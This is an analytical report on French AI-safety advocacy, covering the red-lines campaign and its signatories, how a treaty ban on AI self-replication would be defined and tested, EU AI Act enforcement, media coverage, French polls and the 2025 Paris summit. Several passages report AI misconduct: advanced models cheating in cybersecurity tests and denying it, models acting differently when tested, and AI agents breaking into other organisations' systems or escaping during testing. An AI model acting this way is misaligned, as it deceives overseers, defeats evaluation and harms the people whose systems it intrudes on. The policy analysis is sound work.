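The organisers counted more than 200 prominent individuals, 70 organisations and ten Nobel laureates in their launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), and over 300 individuals and 90 organisations by July 2026. Ségerie now gives the number of Nobel laureates as 12, but only nine of the people on the campaign's front page won a Nobel Prize themselves, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoğlu and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna. The total reaches 12 only if it includes Ahmet Üzümcü, who received the peace prize on behalf of the chemical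 weapons inspectorate he directed, and two scientists from the UN's climate panel, which shared the prize in 2007. One of the two is the climatologist Jean Jouzel, the only French name among the 12.

### Who signed in France

Seven of the 65 people on the front page have clear links with France. Apart from Ségerie and Jouzel, they are:

- Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at Grenoble who won the Turing Award for methods of checking automatically that a system does what its designers specified;
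- Laurence Devillers, the Sorbonne professor of AI;
- Brice Lalonde, a former environment minister;
- Thibaut Bruttin, the head of Reporters Without Borders;
- Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society.

The longer list, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, gives affiliations but not nationalities, so the French signatories can't be counted exactly. Across the two lists, about twenty researchers and professors give a French institution, eight of them the CNRS, the national research centre. The twenty or so include Rufin VanRullen and Andreas Herzig of the CNRS; Céline Hudelot, a professor of computer science; and Anne Alombert, a philosopher at the University of Paris 8 and a member of the French Digital Council. Other signatories include Olivier Grisel, a developer of the widely used machine-learning software scikit-learn; Yann Bonnet, a co-author of the Villani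 report, on which France based its first AI strategy; and Thibaut Giraud, who explains philosophy on YouTube as Monsieur Phi.

Two French members of the European Parliament appear at the end of the list, the Green David Cormand and Christophe Gomart of the conservative Republicans, so support is evidently not limited to one political camp. Maxime Fournes of Pause IA and Siméon Campos of SaferAI are also on the list.

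Later signatories include several schoolteachers and a corporal in the Hautes-Pyrénées fire service, although the organisers invite people "of significant standing or achievement". Because the list mixes experts with members of the public, its length is a poor measure of scientific opinion. The absences are more informative than the length. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but no signatory lists Mistral AI as an employer, and LeCun did not sign. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed as an institution, but no French university or public research body did.

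The campaign's front page carries statements from eight signatories, none of them French, so apart from Ségerie's remark to reporters, the French signatories' reasons mostly have to be inferred from their work. The call does not use the word "extinction". It lists engineered pandemics and the loss of human control, but also disinformation, mass unemployment, the manipulation of children and human rights violations. Bruttin's organisation defends journalists, who have an interest in limiting disinformation. Yann Ferguson, another signatory, is head of science at LaborIA, which studies the effects of AI on work. Jouzel and Lalonde have spent much of their careers on climate change, another danger that no country can deal with alone.

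Devillers is the clearest example of a signatory who did not accept the AI safety movement's whole argument. She dismissed superintelligence in November 2025, two months after the launch. The two positions are compatible, since a chatbot that deceives a child or an elderly person does harm whether or not machines ever surpass humans. CeSIA can fairly cite her as a supporter of red lines, but not of its view of existential risk.

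Press coverage also emphasised the broader concerns. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, gave bans on nuclear launches and mass surveillance as examples. A French reader could support both bans and still agree with LeCun about everything else.

### What a ban on self-replication would require

The example closest to the fears of CeSIA and Pause IA would ban developing or deploying systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", but negotiators would have to define nearly all of its terms.

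An AI model is a set of files, and copying files is trivial, so a useful definition of replication would have to cover a whole sequence in which the system obtains its own files, gains access to another computer, installs itself there, starts running and can repeat the process from the new machine. A system that succeeds at each of these five steps 80 per cent of the time completes the sequence about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 95 per cent per step, it completes the sequence about three times in four. Fairly modest improvements could therefore take a system from mostly failing to mostly succeeding.

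"Authorization" is no easier to define. Programmers already let AI agents start other agents to share a task, and a treaty would have to specify whether general permission given in advance is explicit enough. Developers also use models to write software, so negotiators would have to decide how much a model can contribute to its successor before it counts as improving itself.

The word "capable" makes the ban stricter, because a developer would break it by building such a system, even if the system never escaped. But a developer finds out what a model can do only by testing it, and by the time a test reveals the forbidden capability, the developer has already broken the ban. In practice, a treaty would have to require developers to test models at intervals during training and to stop when a model came close to the limit.

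Inspectors would then need to know how many failed attempts are enough to conclude that a system cannot replicate. If it fails 300 times in a row, they can be about 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 1 per cent. For the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 consecutive failures. They might well need the lower limit, because companies run many agents at once. If 1,200 agents, roughly the number in the OpenAI evaluation of July 2026, each made one attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success, about 12 would succeed.

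These figures are reliable only if the test draws out the system's full ability. A more skilful tester might have got it to succeed, and the system might behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The British AI security institute found that every advanced model it tested had tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises, and that some did not admit it when asked, CeSIA reported in July 2026. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of the Beijing dialogue, would make developers responsible for showing, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross a red line. This would spare inspectors some of the work, but nobody yet knows how to prove this about a large language model.

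Inspectors would also need access to models that companies have not released, including in the United States and China. Models that anyone can download pose another problem, because developers could not recall the copies already in circulation if a later test showed that a model could replicate. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one of the largest downloadable models ever, Kimi K3, in July 2026 without publishing any safety evaluation.

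The organisers cite forecasts that AI will be able to replicate on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. If those forecasts are right, a treaty agreed at the end of 2026 might ban an ability that some systems already had.

A ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons would be much easier to write, because it concerns a decision by a few governments rather than the abilities of thousands of models. Compliance would be harder to check, since no nuclear power is likely to show foreigners its command system.

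### Vagueness, enforcement and the major powers

The organisers endorse no particular red line, so critics could object that the signatories have agreed on very little. Someone who cares only about child safety counts towards the same total as someone who wants to ban self-replication. The organisers reply that negotiators should write the definitions, and that companies have already begun to turn red lines into practical rules. They cite OpenAI's commitment to halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has adequate safeguards. The example shows that a specific threshold is possible, but OpenAI wrote this one for itself and can revise it. CeSIA itself makes the same complaint about how companies assess risk.

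The organisers propose a treaty to set common rules, national authorities to license and audit advanced systems, and an international body, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, to check compliance. Their best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. An AI model would be harder to inspect than a chemical stockpile, which inspectors can weigh and watch burn, because the model takes up only the space of its storage devices and can be copied without leaving a trace.

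The organisers respond to the objection about the major powers by citing the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which middle-sized states negotiated without the largest military powers. These are unconvincing precedents for AI. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty that bans them, and the most powerful AI models come from the United States and China. A coalition without either country would mainly bind countries that were not building such models.

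It could still have some influence through trade, because American companies have to follow European rules to sell in Europe. The organisers also argue that red lines are the minimum that even rivals can agree on, since no government wants an engineered pandemic. This is plausible for pandemics, but less so for autonomous weapons or offensive hacking, which some governments consider useful.

### The response of states

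In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries, with officials from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and elsewhere. They report that the same six concerns came up independently each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" is probably too strong, because all six match the campaign's own examples. The organisers also claim that political leaders, including Pope Francis, have voiced support for binding international guardrails since the launch, but Francis died five months before it.

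To measure support more systematically, CeSIA analysed 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It found that 73 per cent mentioned safety and that more favoured binding rules than voluntary ones. The submissions came from organisations and governments that chose to write, so they show interest in the subject among those who take part in such consultations. CeSIA also drafted the red lines section of a model treaty that the Future of Life Institute published in 2026, which gives sympathetic governments a text to start from.

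The organisers had hoped that states would endorse the first red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026 and agree on a fuller list in Geneva in July. In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, was still seeking an international agreement on AI security and acknowledged that the United States opposed international regulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) adds that Donald Trump had called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". The most concrete proposal came from Finland and Norway, which wanted an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed the proposal, and the EU supported it.

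The proposed body would resemble the independent inspectorate that the red-lines campaign wants, but it would have no prohibitions to enforce until states agreed on some. In July, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 member countries. That organization might eventually produce common standards, but they might differ from those of a body led by Finland and Norway.

### The statement against superintelligence

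In October 2025, a month after the launch of the red-lines campaign, the Future of Life Institute published another appeal. Its signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and control it, and strong public support for doing so. The ban was more precise than the six-month pause of 2023 and narrower than Pause IA's treaty, which would begin with models that already exist. Supporting the ban makes little sense unless one thinks superintelligence is possible, so it suited French sceptics less well than the red lines did.

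A French response in the trade press shows how easily readers could reinterpret the appeal in more familiar terms. Julien Doutremépuich, who directs the French branch of the company Quant AI Lab, wrote in InformatiqueNews that more than 800 people had joined the appeal, which he treated as an echo of the red-lines campaign. He called the fear of losing control of a machine an old myth that the pace of innovation might soon make real. He proposed a right to switch off any AI system, records of its decisions, human approval in critical uses and a rule against leaving moral judgements to machines. A company could adopt all four measures without a ban on superintelligence. He cited as a model France's bioethics laws, which have regulated medical research since 1994.

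### The letter to the European Commission

CeSIA's letter of 9 July 2026 had a much narrower purpose than the earlier appeals because it concerned a law that already existed. CeSIA and six other European organisations, including SaferAI, asked the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Virkkunen to use the powers over general-purpose models that the Commission would gain on 2 August. Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed the letter, as did Brando Benifei and several other members of the European Parliament, and Federico Faroldi, who directs the research centre CERNAI at the University of Pavia.

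French industry had already asked for the opposite in an open letter. In July 2025, 46 chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in applying parts of the AI Act, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). They complained that complex regulation was putting Europe's AI ambitions at risk. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

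The EU has since postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for those built into regulated products to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. The executives got much of what they wanted on high-risk systems but nothing on the models that most concern CeSIA. Mistral later signed the voluntary code that helps developers comply with the general-purpose model duties.

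The signatories of the July 2026 letter feared that the Commission would not use its new enforcement powers. Its AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and intended to continue them after August, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Trump had also threatened reprisals after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another law. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the signatories' warning that "the credibility of the entire regime depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances".

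Chloé Touzet, who leads policy work at SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and perhaps start with cyber risks. She also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible accident had yet drawn attention to them.

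Her advice to concentrate on a few companies partly reflects a shortage of staff. The AI Office had 145 employees, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, which according to Soares still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports them as already in place. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

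Before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, convened a panel of 60 independent experts and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. In late August, once it could enforce the rules, it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to explain their safety and security measures. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that officials were still reviewing the answers and that the requests did not in themselves mean any company had broken the law.

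By 14 October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. The investigation closely fits the letter's call for early action against the most advanced developers. But the letter predates OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face, and the Commission would have had a strong reason to investigate without it.

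The investigation also raises a legal question the signatories had not had to consider, namely whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Virkkunen maintains that the rules apply throughout a model's life cycle. If the Commission's lawyers cannot successfully defend that interpretation, the AI Office will have little power over loss of control during testing, when the most serious known case occurred.

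## Access to the media and French public opinion

Few French people read letters to the European Commission, so to reach a wider public the advocates depended on journalists, broadcasters and video makers, who chose whom to invite and how to introduce them. CeSIA argued in 2024 that informing the public also indirectly informs policymakers, who are often swayed by the concerns of their families and colleagues.

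### Newspapers and the label "expert"

CeSIA got into the press in 2024 with an opinion article, supported by Yoshua Bengio, arguing that governments urgently needed to define red lines for AI. CeSIA was less than a year old, so the support of a Turing Award winner presumably helped it get editors' attention. An opinion article also let CeSIA choose its own words. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie had almost as much freedom in his interview with Techniques de l'Ingénieur that November, but the publication's readers were mainly engineers.

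Pause IA got into the press by protesting. Almost as many journalists as demonstrators came to its first protest in Paris, so it got a good deal of attention for very little effort. But reporters decided who would respond to its claims. In La Tribune, the reporter expressed doubts about Maxime Fournes's warning on AI agents and included objections from Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face. PauseAI credits its French protests with about thirty press articles but gives no readership figure for them.

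Obsant (2026), a French document on the dangers of AI, describes Fournes as both an AI expert with more than ten years' experience and a campaigner for a pause, on a page that also mentions Bengio. The Turkish newspaper Sabah called him an AI expert in its headline. Telecom Paris Alumni's *Revue Telecom* (2026) published a three-page interview with him, titled with a call to act now to keep AI under control. Three students from Telecom Paris, an engineering school, had joined Pause IA's first protest.

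Both labels are accurate. Fournes's ten years of work in deep learning qualify him to explain how models behave, but give him no special authority on whether China would sign a treaty. A reader who sees only the word "expert" may not distinguish his technical knowledge from his political judgement.

The same is true of sceptics. Zonebourse's *Pour Luc Julia, "l'intelligence artificielle n'existe toujours pas"* (2026) calls Luc Julia a specialist and an expert, and notes that people often present him as one of the fathers of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Julia considers the idea of an AI that surpasses humans in every field "complètement ridicule". He also wants the industry to build smaller, specialised systems, but the article does not describe him as a campaigner and quotes nobody who disagrees with him.

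### Radio and television

On 4 February 2025, the public radio station France Culture broadcast a programme about AI that might surpass humans. The word "paranoia" in its title presented fear of such AI as a disorder. SCAI's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025) names the guests as Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a professor of computer science at the Sorbonne; Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at Hugging Face; and Axel Cypel, an engineer and author. The panel included nobody from CeSIA or Pause IA, the French organisations that held this fear.

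Ganascia had already taken part in a public debate in 2020 about what had become of predictions that machines would take over. IRCAM's *Towards a Humanized A.I.?* (2020) lists a France Culture producer as the moderator and Laurence Devillers among the other speakers. Both events are consistent with producers inviting professors they already know, which would explain the advocates' absence, but two events don't establish a pattern.

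By October 2026, broadcasters could open debates about AI with news of the break-ins by AI agents. Public Sénat's *Face au développement de l'IA, l'Europe est-elle trop prudente ?* (2026) opens its debate by mentioning AI systems that escape to colonise websites and the hacking of the Australian government. The guests were all politicians: David Clarinval, a Belgian deputy prime minister; Yvan Verougstraete, a Belgian member of the European Parliament (MEP) from the liberal Renew group; and David Cormand, a French Green MEP.

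Cormand told the programme that there was an existential risk to "our civilisation and our democracy", according to *il y a un risque existentiel pour notre civilisation et notre démocratie* (Poussart, 2026). He had signed the red-lines call, so the campaign had a supporter on a programme broadcast by France 24 and the two parliamentary channels. But he appeared as an elected politician and used "existential risk" loosely, since a country can lose its democracy without humanity losing control of its future. The presenters had also asked whether Europe was being too cautious. That is a question about regulation, and a guest can mention existential risk in answering it without having to defend the idea against a sceptical scientist.

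### Laurence Devillers's warning in December 2026

Two months later Public Sénat broadcast a warning from Devillers, who in November 2025 had dismissed talk of superintelligence as marketing. *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »* (Jourdin, 2026) introduces her as a professor of AI at Sorbonne University who is alerting viewers to the dangers of a technology that is developing ever faster. The headline comes from her warning that without guardrails society is heading for major risks.

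She probably still held her earlier view of superintelligence when she warned of "major risks". She had signed the red-lines call two months before she dismissed superintelligence, so she already wanted firm limits on AI, and "major risks" could mean chatbots that manipulate children as easily as a loss of control. The summary may suggest a change of mind because it asks whether AI can escape its creators and whether machines will soon be more intelligent than people, but those questions came from the programme. Evidence that she had changed her mind would have to include a statement from her about superintelligence itself.

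Her appearance still helped the advocates in one respect. As a professor with no connection to Pause IA, she told a television audience that AI needed limits, and the channel presented her as an expert giving a warning.

### YouTube channels and podcasts

CeSIA reached its largest audience through YouTube. By the end of 2024 it had collaborated with, advised or given interviews to nine French video makers, and one of the resulting videos drew more than three million views in a month. CeSIA estimated that this video had reached almost 10 per cent of French YouTube viewers, assuming that half of French people watch YouTube.

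The arithmetic is about right if every view came from a different person in France, since three million is 9 per cent of half the population, or about 34 million people. But some people watch a video twice, and French speakers also live in Belgium, Switzerland, Quebec and much of Africa. If a third of the views were repeats or came from abroad, the share would fall to 6 per cent. That would still be a very large audience for an organisation with eight employees, and about 20,000 times the number who marched in Paris in November 2026.

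When CeSIA only advises on a video, the video maker presents the argument, and viewers judge it by how much they trust someone they may have watched for years. No one has to decide whether to call CeSIA's staff experts or activists. La Tribune's reporter found a sceptic to reply, but a video maker does not have to. In return, CeSIA gives up control of the final script, and viewers may not realise that an organisation with a position on the subject helped to prepare the video.

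Some video makers may have reached similar conclusions without CeSIA's help. It is unclear whether Thibaut Giraud, the philosophy YouTuber who signed the red-lines call, was one of the nine.

A podcast by the IT firm Delaware gave Fournes a friendly hearing among people who work with AI. Delaware introduced him as a co-founder of Pause IA and told listeners that the episode took an unexpected turn, because the series normally discussed the technology's "infinite potential". It emphasised his move from a successful career in AI to raising the alarm. Delaware called the dangers real and often overlooked, but attributed only to Fournes the claim that they could be as devastating as the atomic bomb.

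### A journalist doubts his own scepticism

In September 2026, the French journalist Rémi Noyon began to question whether his colleagues, who mostly laugh at predictions of extinction, were right to do so. In *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, Noyon (2026) recalls joking with "anti-doomer" colleagues about whether humanity had a 10 per cent chance of dying out before 2030 or the reverse. He was familiar with the sceptics' arguments that claims of imminent human-level AI keep investors interested, and that the increasingly urgent statements of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, might reflect nerves before a stock-market flotation. But he wondered whether dismissing the warnings was short-sighted, or even a kind of misplaced disdain.

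Noyon took his reasons from the history of climate change. About ten years earlier, critics had accused people who predicted the collapse of civilisation of dramatising the danger instead of asking who would suffer, when, and who would profit. More measured accounts then prevailed, but research on tipping points made catastrophe hard to rule out completely. Noyon also recalled that many of those who first played down climate change were geologists. They were slow to accept that humans could alter the atmosphere because they were used to thinking about long cycles and immense natural forces, and some had links to the fossil fuel industry. He suspected that his own amusement at American developers who say they are building a "god in a box" might be a similar mistake.

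The comparison explains how intelligent people can miss a danger, but it is not evidence that catastrophic AI risk is real. Climate scientists could correct the geologists with measurements of the atmosphere. A sceptic about AI could also point to predicted catastrophes that never happened.

Noyon defends the "doomers" against the common complaint that they never explain how extinction would happen, since their books do contain scenarios. But he kept one serious objection, which is that they slide from one claim to another. They give examples of AI making existing threats worse, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, then conclude that a superintelligence will take over. He compares the first picture to polytheism, in which the gods take sides in human quarrels, and the second to monotheism, in which a single power stands above everyone. The objection also applies to CeSIA, which prefers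 to talk about failures already demonstrated, because most of those are better evidence of misuse than of a machine choosing to get rid of people.

Noyon was less impressed by the remedies. He read a plan from the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Each country discloses its computing power, training stops, and inspectors make random visits to data centres. Later, they build new data centres within range of each other's missiles, so that either could destroy the other's capacity. Noyon found this the funniest part, and asked his readers not to laugh at the idea that an American president would have an epiphany.

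His essay suggests that a French sceptic can stop dismissing the danger without believing in a pause. It is weaker evidence of the French advocates' influence, because Amodei and his fellow developers had provoked the discussion that unsettled him, and he turned to an American group to learn how a slowdown might work.

### What the French told Public First

Noyon published his essay on the last day of the most detailed French poll on the subject. Public First, a British research firm, questioned 2,094 adults in France online between 13 and 15 September 2026 for the news organisation Politico. The firm also questioned more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. Clubic reported the French answers.

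| Subject | Answer | Share of French respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Almost certain to happen | 12.2% |
| | Substantial risk | 23.5% |
| | Moderate risk | 26.6% |
| | No danger at all | 6.3% |
| The most advanced models | Pause development | 48.3% |
| | Continue development | 33.4% |
| France falling behind in return for safer AI | Acceptable | 42.6% |
| | Unacceptable | 40.2% |
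| Laboratory staff who warn of extinction | Sincere | 49.2% |
| | Marketing | 25.4% |

The first three answers add up to the 62.3 per cent who saw at least a moderate risk. That total depends heavily on the word "moderate", which one person may use for a 2 per cent risk and another for 30 per cent. Without the people who chose that answer, the share falls to 35.7 per cent. Even so, almost twice as many people thought AI was certain or nearly certain to destroy humanity as thought there was no danger.

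Since 62.3 per cent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk and only 48.3 per cent chose a pause, at least 14 per cent saw the risk but did not choose a pause.

The wording of the pause option may also have increased support for it. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report based on Politico's article, explains that respondents who chose it were agreeing that AI was already good enough and that a halt would reduce the risks. Someone who was just tired of new chatbots could choose that answer without thinking about extinction. Digi24 also wrote that a majority of adults wanted development suspended, but in France the pause had a clear lead with just under half of respondents.

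Caution led by 14.9 points when Public First asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, but by only 2.4 points when it asked whether France could accept falling behind. The Ukrainian news site Irtafax gives the margin of error as 2.2 points either way for each country, so the second result is effectively a tie. Among men, 50.3 per cent refused to let France fall behind, compared with 31 per cent of women. A large part of the public therefore agrees with the French officials who fear national decline, and Pause IA's difficulty in explaining what France would gain from a moratorium is a weakness with voters.

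Support for a pause crossed party lines, at 55.8 per cent among people who planned to vote for the left-wing Nouveau Front populaire, 50.6 per cent for Ensemble, the centrist alliance formed around Emmanuel Macron, and 48.4 per cent for the far-right Rassemblement national. Margins of error are wider for these smaller groups of voters. For a group of 300 people, the margin would be almost 6 points, so the gap between Ensemble and the Rassemblement national may be due to chance.

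Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, regarded the results as a typical technology panic, in which people fear a technology before they have much experience of it. In France, 22 per cent of respondents never used AI and another 14.2 per cent used it less than a few times a month. But his explanation does not fit the youngest adults. Among those aged 18 to 24, only 4.8 per cent never used AI, yet 55.3 per cent wanted a pause, the highest share of any age group.

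### An unusual week

Respondents answered just after a series of alarming news stories. On 9 September the journal Le Grand Continent reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and that one of the company's leading engineers put the risk of AI annihilating humanity above 10 per cent. *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) quotes Coxon as insisting that his colleagues' fear was not a marketing operation. Four days later Public First began asking people whether such warnings were marketing. In the middle of the month Amodei called for a slower race, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. On 14 September, during the interviews, Donald Trump called the extinction risk a hoax.

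These events may have raised the figures for fear and sincerity, or Trump's remark may have had the opposite effect on some people. A single poll cannot distinguish lasting opinion from a reaction to the news.

France was not unusual among the six countries in its support for a pause or its perception of risk. Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in the United Kingdom. Close to two-thirds of respondents in France, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada saw at least a moderate risk, while noticeably fewer did in Germany and Spain. The French differed in their attitude to falling behind, which about 53 per cent of British and Canadian respondents were prepared to accept.

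### Earlier polls and the question of a trend

No earlier French poll appears to have asked the same questions, so the nearest comparisons all have faults.

| When | Pollster | Subject | Result for France |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2023 | Ipsos | A pause in AI development | 68% in favour |
| 2022 to 2025 | Ipsos | AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks | Agreement up 10 points |
| January–April 2025 | Pew Research Center | Excitement or concern about AI in daily life | "More excited" not the largest group |
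| Published September 2026 | Mandate | The merits of AI | 41–45% neutral or unsure (range for five countries including France) |
| September 2026 | Public First | A pause for the most advanced models | 48.3% in favour |

Taken at face value, the survey results suggest that support for a pause fell by about 20 points in the years when CeSIA and Pause IA were campaigning, but that conclusion is as unsafe as the opposite one. Public First offered a definite alternative, continued development with significant benefits, and 18.3 per cent of respondents chose neither option. Of the rest, 59 per cent favoured a pause, which removes more than half of the apparent fall. Ipsos also did its survey at an alarming time, a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute's letter and around the time of the statement on extinction.

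Broader surveys show the French becoming more comfortable with AI in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Ipsos data to show that the share of French respondents who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 10 points. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* places France in the less negative group. But Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which draws on telephone interviews in France, found that the excited were not the largest group in any of the 25 countries surveyed, as Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* points out.

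Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, reports that more than four in ten people in France, Germany, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or unsure about AI's merits in Mandate's survey of nine countries, and concludes that the public wants rules rather than bans. This is a reason to be careful with all these numbers, because people without a settled opinion are especially likely to be influenced by a question's wording or the week's news. Many of them could also tell one pollster that AI might destroy humanity and another that they had no strong view of it without contradicting themselves, since a technology can be useful every day and still carry a small chance of disaster.

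### A gap that is older than the advocates

The polls show a gap between the French public and the people who spoke for French AI. In 2024 the government's Artificial Intelligence Commission asked whether people should be afraid of AI and answered "No", and in September 2026 Mistral AI rejected the idea of a pause that nearly half the public supported. The comparison is loose, since nobody put Public First's questions to a sample of French scientists and officials. European leaders had also begun to change their positions, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had endorsed a slowdown.

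CeSIA and Pause IA cannot have created this gap, because Ipsos found it in 2023, before CeSIA existed and before Fournes joined PauseAI. In 2026, results in other countries with different campaigns and politicians were also close to the French ones, which points to shared causes such as the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from American laboratories.

The advocates could still have added to the public's concern, but their most successful video could have directly accounted for only a small part of it. France has about 54 million adults. If all three million views had come from different French adults, and the video had persuaded every one of them that the risk was at least moderate, it would account for less than 6 of Public First's 62 points. The true figure must be much lower, since some viewers were already worried and others would have remained unconvinced. This estimate excludes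 the effects of the other eight video makers and of viewers passing the argument on to friends. Measuring those effects would require surveys, preferably before and after a video came out, that asked people both what they had seen and what they feared.

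## The Paris summit of February 2025

On 10 and 11 February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in a series that Britain had started to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Because the French government chose the subjects, invited the speakers and prepared the declaration, the summit was the clearest test of whether the advocates could influence their own state. It was a hard test, since CeSIA had existed for less than a year.

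### What Bletchley Park and Seoul had promised

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, describes its aims in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a personal commentary published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The British government wanted to strengthen the science of frontier risks, give companies a place to present and improve their safety rules, and start cooperation between rival states. The dangers that concerned it included AI help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the difficulty of controlling increasingly autonomous systems.

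The scientific aim led to the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio's direction. They presented an interim version at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. Ségerie wanted the law to require this kind of policy.

France's attitude was ambiguous before the summit. Seven months earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy institute, pointed out that France had signed the international declarations on grave threats to humanity while playing those threats down. It also noted that the summit's organiser had led the government's Artificial Intelligence Commission, which suspected that talk of risk helped protect the dominant American companies from competition.

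### A new name and five subjects

Anne Bouverot was co-chair of the commission and then President Macron's special envoy. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its own the AI Safety Summit. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* divides the work into five tracks: innovation and culture, the future of work, trusted AI, public-interest AI, and global governance. "Public-interest AI" meant shared data, open models and other tools that countries and non-profits could use without depending on a few large companies.

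The summit's track on trusted AI covered safety, together with disinformation, ethics and discrimination. Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, led it. The organisers promised to deal with the effect of AI on cybersecurity and with "serious risks that could result from malicious use". They did not mention loss of control, and Bouverot said in an interview before the summit that there was no evidence of that risk yet. The organisers had clearly accepted only one of CeSIA's three kinds of risk, malicious use.

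*Sécurité* can mean either safety or security, which helped to hide the difference. On the last day, 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity specialists were due to practise managing crises involving AI systems, so an official could truthfully reply to a complaint from CeSIA that *sécurité* was on the programme.

Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI write in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the summit played down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI. They put the phrase in quotation marks but don't attribute it. In the press kit, Bouverot similarly promised "a shift from science fiction to reality", and at the opening ceremony she said it was "high time" to make that shift, according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

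She was more balanced elsewhere. She left some room for discussing the risks when she told AFP, "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks" (The News International, *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*). Bouverot (2025), in *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, warned Europe against impeding AI "through excessive caution", but she listed loss of control first among the public's concerns. She still gave that fear no place in the programme.

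The change also had an economic motive. A few days before the summit, Neuillé (2025) wrote in *From Safety To Action* that Macron hoped to use it to promote French leadership in AI. Macron then announced €109 billion of private investment in France. This was more than four times the €25 billion of public money over five years that the Artificial Intelligence Commission had requested, but the companies supplying it could still change their plans.

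Ursula von der Leyen followed with a European fund of €200 billion, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh. Campos and Touzet list €150 billion from European companies and €58 billion from the Commission, which probably overlap with the €200 billion. The summit's public-interest side received far less. BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* mentions a new $400 million partnership, about a third of one per cent of the French investment total.

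### A year of preparation

Before the summit, the organisers held five meetings for civil society, which more than 500 organisations attended. They set up working groups with over 700 participants, or over 800 according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). There was also a public consultation, and its part for experts and civil society took place in October 2024, according to the AI & Society Institute's *News and events*.

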